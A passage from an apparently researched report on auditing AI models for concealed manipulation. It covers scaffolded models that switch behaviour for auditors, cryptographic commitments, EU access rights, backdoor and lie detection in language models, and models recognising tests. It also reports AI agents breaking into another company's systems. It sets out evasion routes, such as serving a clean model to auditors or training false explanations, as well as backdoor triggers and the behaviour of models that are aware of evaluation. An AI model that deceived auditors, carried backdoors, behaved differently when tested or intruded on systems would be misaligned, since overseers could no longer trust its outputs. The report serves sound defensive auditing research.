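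Goyal, Cen and Ho conclude that regulators should set access, data and computing power together, and that an auditor who cannot get one may be able to bargain for more of another. This has limits for manipulation, because in their results no amount of data made up for seeing only the model's decisions. A larger sample also does not help an auditor who is shown a clean model, because it only gives a more precise measure of that model's gap, not the gap in the model users get.

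### Why CAD-Detect can work on decisions alone

The probe's AUROC of 0.50 is compatible with the results of CAD-Detect, which distinguished scaffolded models from honest ones using only their decisions. CAD-Detect compares many decisions from the same model, while the probe scores each response separately and was not trained on data from the model under audit.

An auditor who had gathered a few hundred answers from one of the 1,500 models could often have caught the false ones by comparing decisions on neighbouring inputs. Suppose an owner reverses one answer in ten at random, and an input has fifteen neighbours that should all get the same decision. Most of the neighbours will show the wrong decision only about 3 times in 100,000, so a reversed answer stands out. The method fails as the share of reversed answers approaches a half, because the decisions become uninformative. CAD-Detect avoids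 this problem as long as the model answers real records truthfully, as a scaffolded model does.

An auditor who studies one model at length can also learn far more from its hidden layers than the probe's results suggest. In the first layer of a typical small network, each unit multiplies the five features by five weights, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Six honest responses in which a unit's output is positive are normally enough to calculate its weights and constant. The auditor can then predict the unit's output for any input, and a response computed from a different input will almost always miss the prediction in some of the 32 units. An auditor who already has the weights doesn't need these six responses.

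Averaging helps the probe too. An AUROC of 0.69 corresponds to a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations between honest and false responses, if both follow bell curves of equal width. The average of 100 false responses would then be about seven standard errors from the honest average, so weak evidence about single answers can add up to strong evidence about an owner. This estimate is too optimistic, because a probe may make the same mistake on every response from an unfamiliar model.

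### Limits of the experiment

The researchers trained the probe on about a thousand models whose inner workings and deceptive answers they knew. An auditor has no such collection of lenders' models and would have to train stand-ins. In the experiment, the stand-ins and the audited models had exactly the same layers, and the results don't show what happens when they differ. Many commercial lending models are sets of decision trees, which have no hidden layers.

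To use the probe on hidden layers, an auditor would also have to collect a batch of responses from the audited model first. Before the test, the researchers rescaled each model's internal values using their average and spread over all its responses, honest and false.

The study's contour plots of the trade-off between data, access and computing power show the best test AUROC from 64 runs. If the runs were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.02, the best would typically be about 0.05 above the average, so an ordinary probe will probably do worse than the plots show. The gains in the table above are instead averages over data and probe sizes.

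A more basic limit is that the experiment produced its false responses by having the right model answer the wrong input, so the internal state contradicts the query. In a scaffolded model, the harmless model answers the query itself, so its hidden layers fit the input. A probe trained to detect mismatches between input and internal state would find none. The auditor could still look for a change of model. If the harmless model is a separate network, first-layer weights calculated from real records will fail to predict its hidden layers on the copies. Goyal, Cen and Ho did not test this check, and an owner could evade it by training a single network to play both parts.

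### When the internal states come from a clean model

Goyal, Cen and Ho suggest that access helps because many layers of internal values are harder to fake than one decision. They add that the auditor needs a capable probe and must check consistency over many samples. Their argument is sound for cases where the owner invents internal values or borrows them from another input.

An owner can serve the whole audit a clean model that decides by the size of the loan, and return that model's real scores and hidden layers. Every internal check passes because the responses are genuine. The owner can also hand over the clean model's real weights and code. The auditor can then recompute every answer, find no switch in the code, and correctly conclude that this model is harmless, while customers get their decisions from another one.

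However, weights make a second source much more useful. An auditor with the weights can run a real customer's application through the model and check whether it gives the decision the customer received. This removes some of the ordinary differences between two interfaces, but not errors in the customer's record. If the clean model and the real one disagreed on 2 per cent of applicants, about 150 accurate records would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one contradiction. For a lender that decides by gender alone, ten records would nearly always be enough.

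### Binding the owner to one model

Cryptography can tie the audited model to the one customers use without making the model public. A commitment is a short code computed from the model's weights. It reveals nothing about the weights, but the owner cannot later present different weights that match it. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner prove a statement about the committed model, such as that it rejects a particular application, without revealing anything else.

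*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two fit together, using an insurance company as the example.

1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor tests the committed model, with proofs that each result is correct.
3. If the model passes, the auditor certifies the commitment.
4. Each customer's decision comes with a proof that the certified model made it.

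A company that used a different model for customers could not produce a valid proof in the last step, so the protection works only if customers, or software acting for them, check the proofs. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) works through a case in which a bank proves to an auditor that its declared credit-risk model produced the scores for a set of approved inputs. The proof shows that the bank computed those scores correctly, but not which model it uses to score everyone else.

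*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to explanations. Its system proves that the owner ran every stage of LIME correctly on the committed model. Otherwise, a bank could mislead a customer without changing the model, for instance by choosing settings or altered copies of the input that give a favourable explanation.

- **Copies.** The bank commits to a random number in advance and the customer sends another. Together they determine the altered copies, so neither side can choose convenient ones.
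- **Weights for the copies.** The proof checks each copy's weight against a table of precomputed values, because the exponential function is costly to prove directly.
- **Answers.** The proof confirms that the committed model produced the answer to every copy.
- **Linear fit.** The proof verifies that the bank's solution is close to the best one, which takes less work than solving the problem again.

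The last stage relies on a standard result in optimisation. Let $l(w)$ be the error of the bank's linear model $w$, including the penalty on complicated explanations, and let $w^*$ be the best possible linear model. A related problem, called the dual, has a value $g(u,v)$ that never exceeds $l(w^*)$. Therefore

$$l(w)-l(w^*)\;\le\;l(w)-g(u,v)\;\le\;\epsilon ,$$

and the bank only has to prove the second inequality, which involves no unknown quantities, to show that its explanation is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum.

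Yadav and colleagues tested the system on the census, German Credit and credit default data, using a server with 64 processors. The models were networks with two layers of 16 hidden units each, and forests of five or six trees.

| | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, one variant | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| LIME, most expensive variant | about 1.5 minutes | about 0.12 seconds | about 13 KB |
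| BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |

BorderLIME looks for the nearest input with the opposite decision and explains the model there, which avoids empty explanations for people far from the cut-off. Converting the networks to the whole-number arithmetic that the proofs require reduced their accuracy by about 1 percentage point.

At 1.17 minutes each, proofs for a million decisions a year would keep two or three such servers busy all year. A bank could afford that, but each explanation used only 300 copies, compared with the 5,000 that the LIME paper used for timing. If proof time grew in proportion, one proof would take about 20 minutes. The networks were also tiny, and a larger model would take longer.

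### What the proofs leave open

A commitment holds the owner to one model, but that model can be scaffolded. An owner could commit to a network that treats LIME's perturbed copies differently from real records, run LIME on it honestly, and attach a valid proof to a misleading explanation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop an owner from training a model to give biased decisions and innocent-looking explanations.

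The commitment is still valuable because it prevents the owner's best evasion, which is to answer the auditor's real records with a different model from the one customers get. The owner must either let the bias show in the audit or remove it. CAD-Detect then works under the conditions Carmichael and Scheirer designed it for, and the owner again needs a detector that can tell copies from real people. ExpProof's settings make them harder to tell apart, because the noise added to its copies is only a fifth as wide as each numeric feature's natural spread. Two features with a correlation of 0.8 would still have a correlation of 0.77 among the copies, compared with 0.4 if the noise were as wide as the natural spread.

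Yadav and colleagues point out that preventing a trained-in deception would require a proof of training, which shows how the owner produced the model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the owner commits to the training data and the weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later request the result of any calculation on the committed data and model, such as a count of refusals by gender, with a proof that the result is correct. Confidential-PROFITT proves that the owner trained a decision tree under fairness constraints. Researchers are now extending proofs of training to much larger models, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes one for language models.

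Luck and colleagues show that an owner who knows the audit data in advance can forge the training data so that even a correctly trained model passes the audit but misbehaves on other data. One of their models scored over 99 per cent on the audit data and below 30 per cent on new data from the same source. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. Their remedy is to test on data that is independent of the model and its training data, so the owner must commit to both before seeing the auditor's records. The altered copies of records that LIME generates pose a harder problem, because an owner can guess what they will look like without seeing any.

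Proving every decision may also be unnecessary. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for language-model services, has the provider commit to a reference model and to a record of each response, which takes about 1 KB per token (a word or part of a word). The auditor poses as an ordinary user, then reveals its identity and demands a proof after receiving the answer. If a lender used a second model for 5 per cent of its customers, an auditor who demanded proofs for 60 randomly chosen decisions would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. This requires that the lender not know beforehand which decisions will be checked, and that the customers' applications be genuine.

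A proof also doesn't show that the inputs were right. A customer knows her own income, but cannot check a figure that the bank calculated about her from other sources. A bank could hide gender in such a figure, and the committed model would process it correctly.

### Legal rights of access

An auditor with no legal right to access gets only what the model's owner agrees to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho, the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

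In the European Union, the AI Act gives public authorities stronger rights over high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. For a lender, the responsible authority is normally the national financial supervisor. The European Commission's text of *Article 74*, as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to give the authority full access to their documentation and their training, validation and testing data. The authority can get the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and if tests based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

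This order makes sense for fairness, where data matter most, but it is less suited to manipulation, where the provider's data and documentation may describe the clean model. A supervisor who suspects a switch would first have to show that ordinary tests cannot settle the question, and a positive result from CAD-Detect could support the request for further access. Article 74 does not mention weights or hidden layers. Article 21 lets authorities request a high-risk system's automatically generated logs, as far as the provider controls them.

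These rights will not have their full effect on lenders for some time. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, with the earlier date applying to credit scoring. Until then, a supervisor can hardly argue that it needs source code to check requirements that do not yet bind the lender.

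The European Commission has wider powers over general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the Commission's text of *Article 92*, its AI Office may evaluate such a model when the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The office can request access through an API or to the source code, and a provider that refuses faces fines. The article applies from 2 August 2026, according to *Article 92* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial edition of the Act.

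The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lets the Commission request the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission may request every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of the Commission's activity, to the extent that the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it.

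Turning off the logs would stop a provider from studying the evaluators' queries and preparing answers to them. The provider would still know about the evaluation, since it has to grant the access. The right to inspect the hosting infrastructure may matter more, because evaluators could use it to check which model answers ordinary users. None of these powers covers a bank's lending model, and outside researchers can use them only if the Commission appoints them as independent experts.

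The Digital Services Act, which covers the disputes over social media data, applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, approved researchers can obtain data for studying systemic risks, and the platform must explain its algorithms to regulators on request. Article 69 allows the Commission to inspect a company's premises and demand explanations of its IT systems and algorithms, and Article 72 allows it to order access to databases and algorithms. An inspector with these powers can compare the research interface that the platform designed with the system that serves the public, instead of relying on the interface alone.

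## Do these tests work on language models?

The European Commission has its widest rights of access to general-purpose models, the best known of which are language models. But researchers have tested the methods for catching scaffolded models almost entirely on tables, usually with a few dozen columns or fewer and at most a hundred or so. Every row of a table has the same columns, so an auditor can change one value and measure how far the altered row is from real ones. Text has no fixed columns, so it is harder to produce realistic altered copies and to judge the model's answers to them.

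### Copies with missing words

LIME makes its copies of a text by deleting words at random. For example, "The movie was bad" can become "movie bad" (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, *LIME-LLM*, 2026). The classifier learned from natural sentences, so its answers to such fragments are unreliable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such answers as extrapolation, because the model never trained on anything similar.

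The fragments also help an owner recognise the queries. If LIME deletes each word of a 20-word review with probability one half, only about one copy in 5,000 keeps 18 words or more. A detector should easily spot the rest among news articles or legal documents. It would probably make more mistakes on search queries or chat messages, where real people also write in fragments.

Mihaila and colleagues' tool keeps some words of the original and has a second language model fill the gaps with fluent text, instead of deleting the other words. The second model tries to preserve the classifier's decision in half of the copies and to reverse it in the other half. The tool needs only 20 copies per explanation, so an owner would see a much smaller burst of similar queries. But the machine-written replacements may leave traces of their own, and an owner could train a detector on those.

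The test used 150 texts, covering film reviews, hate speech and ungrammatical sentences. AUROC measured how well the tool's attributions matched the words that human annotators had marked as important. The tool scored 0.68 on the reviews and 0.60 on the ungrammatical sentences. The reported improvement over LIME implies that LIME scored only about 0.25 on the ungrammatical sentences, worse than a random ranking. None of the classifiers had hidden behaviour. Agreement with human annotators is also a doubtful measure for an audit. If a classifier secretly rejects CVs because of the applicant's first name, a correct explanation would rank the name highly, but no annotator would mark it as important.

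### Which texts are neighbours?

CAD-Detect looks for the nearest real records, so it needs a measure of distance. Counting shared words works badly because "I would watch this again" and "I would not watch this again" differ by one word but should get opposite labels, while two glowing reviews may share no words. A classifier that treats explanation tools and real users the same way could therefore look abnormal.

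An auditor could instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Mihaila and colleagues average the two measures to decide how much weight each copy should get. That average might also work as a distance for CAD-Detect, but someone would first have to measure the gaps that honest text classifiers produce with it.

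Comparing two explanations is also less informative on text, since Krishna and colleagues found little agreement between explainers on news articles. LIME's own explanations of text may be unstable, which *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) investigates using adversarial attacks.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have built a scaffolded text classifier or language model to fool LIME or SHAP, or published a test for one, although work outside the research literature would be easy to miss. Slack and colleagues' rule would carry over to text, since it needs only a detector that separates the copies from real inputs, but the replication by Chauhan and colleagues again used tabular data. The evidence on text comes from research on two related problems, hidden triggers and lies.

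### Does the stated reason fit the text?

Unlike lending models, language models can give an auditor reasons in words. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, used such reasons to look for backdoors, in which a secret trigger makes the model output a label the attacker chose. A backdoored model, like a scaffolded one, applies a different rule to certain inputs. The tester does not know the trigger, so ordinary tests never set it off.

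Their check, Groundedness Drift, takes one query per text.

1. The auditor asks the classifier for a label and a one-sentence summary of its answer.
2. A simple program measures how much of the summary comes from the text.
3. The auditor rejects the answer, or sends it to a human reviewer, if the summary has less support in the text than nearly all summaries of clean texts with the same label.

The score is

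$$D(x)=1-\max\{G_{\text{words}}(x,r),\,G_{\text{clause}}(x,r)\},$$

where $x$ is the text and $r$ the summary. $G_{\text{words}}$ is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the text. $G_{\text{clause}}$ is the similarity between the summary and the closest clause of the text, with rare words counting more. A high $D$ is suspicious.

One of their examples is a review whose writer had to look away because the film was "god awful". Inserting the meaningless string "cf" makes the backdoored model label it positive. If the model then summarised its answer as "A moving and superbly acted drama", no content word would match the review and $D$ would be close to 1. For a clean copy of the review, two of the three content words in the summary "The viewer had to look away" appear in the text, so $D$ would be at most 0.33.

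Liu and Zou planted backdoors in two language models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with about seven billion parameters. They used four triggers: a rare string, a pair of rare strings, a fixed sentence, and a natural-sounding sentence about a shop visit. Without a check, the models gave at least 98.7 per cent of the triggered texts the attacker's label. The table gives the range over the four triggers.

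| Task | Qwen: AUROC | Qwen: attacks let through | Mistral: AUROC | Mistral: attacks let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.996–1.000 | 0–0.7% | 0.995–1.000 | 0–0.4% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 0.996–1.000 | 0–0.6% | 0.998–1.000 | 0% |
| Type of question | 0.999–1.000 | 0% | 1.000 | 0% |
| Toxic comments | 0.983–0.989 | 1.3–1.9% | 0.994–0.995 | 1.3–1.4% |
| News topics | 0.749–0.994 | 1.2–50.3% | 0.993–0.996 | 1.0% |

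The check rejected at most 3.7 per cent of the clean texts. Its one serious failure was on Qwen, for news topics with the natural-sounding trigger, where half of the attacks got through. Mistral did not have this problem, so the cause is probably the way Qwen writes its summaries. On one of the three backdoored versions of Qwen, averaging the scores of five different summaries raised the AUROC for this case to 0.90, though the check then rejected 7 per cent of the clean texts.

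The percentages in the table are slightly favourable to the method. To compare detectors fairly, Liu and Zou set every cut-off afterwards, using the same clean texts on which they measured false alarms. An auditor would have to set the cut-off in advance.

Groundedness Drift had a higher AUROC than every rival in every case, but one rival's results may hide a useful signal. BBCaL changes a text step by step and checks whether the label stays the same, much as an explainer does. Its lowest AUROC was 0.07, meaning it almost always ranked triggered texts as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing its scores would raise that to 0.93, and would give 0.84 in the case where Groundedness Drift had only 0.75. One possible explanation is that the trigger keeps the label the same while the rest of the text changes. However, reversing scores after seeing the results is not a fair test, and it would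 help little on question types, where BBCaL's AUROC was close to 0.5 for three of the four triggers.

### When the attacker also writes the reason

In all the cases above, the attacker trained the model to give a false label but did not train its explanations. Liu and Zou also tested an attacker who trains the model to give both the false label and a convincing reason drawn from the text. They ran this test on only one task, news topics, and one model, Qwen.

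A second stage, meant to counter this attacker, tests texts that pass the first. The auditor asks the model for exact quotations that support its label. The model then classifies the quotations alone, the article without them, and each of up to five parts of the article. If the whole article gets the label "science" but most parts get "sport", something other than the topic may have decided the label. The two stages together take up to 12 queries per text.

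| | Groundedness Drift alone | With the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.37–0.57 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Attacks let through, rejecting 10% of clean texts | 69–92% | 46–63% |
| Attacks let through, rejecting 20% of clean texts | 46–86% | 43–51% |

Groundedness Drift alone did no better than guessing, and even with the second stage, about half of the attacks succeeded. Among articles with valid quotations, half or more of the attacks still succeeded, so badly formed quotations do not explain the failure. A valid quotation can contain the trigger sentence. The second stage also relies on the backdoored model to judge its own evidence. Liu and Zou suggest a separate model might do this better, though it would cost more.

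This weaker result matters more for auditing a suspicious owner. The high detection rates apply when an outsider has tampered with a model and the company using it wants to detect the tampering. An owner who hides a bias controls both the decision and the stated reason. A lender could refuse a woman a loan because of her gender and have the model write that the loan is large relative to her income. Every word of that reason would come from her application, so the check would find nothing wrong.

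### Lies that a probe can detect

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* includes an experiment on whether an auditor can tell that a language model's reply is a lie. Goyal, Cen and Ho used four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and false replies. In the training conversations, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for instance that Bishkek is the name of a city. An instruction hidden from the user tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it normally gets right.

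Each model had its own probe, trained on up to 3,000 conversations and tested on new statements. The probe received the user's message and the reply, but not the hidden instruction. Further levels of access added eight numbers summarising the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, then the model's internal state at six depths, starting near the output. The table shows the average AUROC for probes with about 2,000 parameters trained on 3,000 conversations.

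| Model | Reply text only | + word probabilities | + hidden layer nearest the output | + five deeper layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Access to the first hidden layer brought most of the improvement, though in the experiment on manipulated answers, access to the layer nearest the input also helped. More conversations did not make up for a lack of access. On average, probes with access to one hidden layer and 100 conversations reached 0.92, slightly better than probes with access to no hidden layers and 3,000 conversations.

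These figures probably overstate how well the probes detect lying in general. The model had the hidden instruction in its context when it produced the internal states, so a probe may partly have learned to detect an instruction to deceive. Goyal, Cen and Ho raise this possibility and tested the trained probes on three other kinds of lie. The results below are for full access and 3,000 training conversations, averaged over probe sizes.

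| Kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
| Picks a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |
| Claims the opposite of its usual self-description | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |

The probes averaged 0.67 on new kinds of lie, compared with 0.99 on the kind used in training. More training data or more access to the model sometimes made them worse. With full access, the average on new lies fell from 0.70 to 0.67 as the number of training conversations rose from 100 to 3,000. For Llama and Mistral, probes that saw only the text and word probabilities did better on wrong answers to dangerous questions than probes that saw every hidden layer. This is probably because the extra data and access fitted the probes more closely to one kind of lie.

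An auditor with enough access could create training examples for a lie probe by instructing the audited model to lie, but the owner's deception would probably differ from those lies. A lie probe may also be unsuited to a scaffolded model. The probe is meant to detect replies that contradict what the model would otherwise answer, but the model's harmless half gives its usual answer to altered copies of an input.

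### Models that recognise a test without a switch

Language models can often tell a test from real use, even without a built-in detector. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models up to five closed questions about each one. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open-weight models and found an internal signal in all of them that separated test prompts from real ones. In the Olmo models, whose developers publish each stage of training, the signal was present before any fine-tuning. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies to test prompts gave no sign of recognising a test.

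A language model's ability to recognise tests, like the detector in a scaffolded model, depends on signs of a test in the input, and a model that acts on this recognition could behave better for an auditor than for users. But this can happen without the owner building in a switch, so the code may contain no branch to find, and a difference in behaviour would not prove that anyone intended to deceive. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise tests, but they cite other experiments in which strengthening or removing the internal signal of being tested changed behaviour relevant to safety. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.
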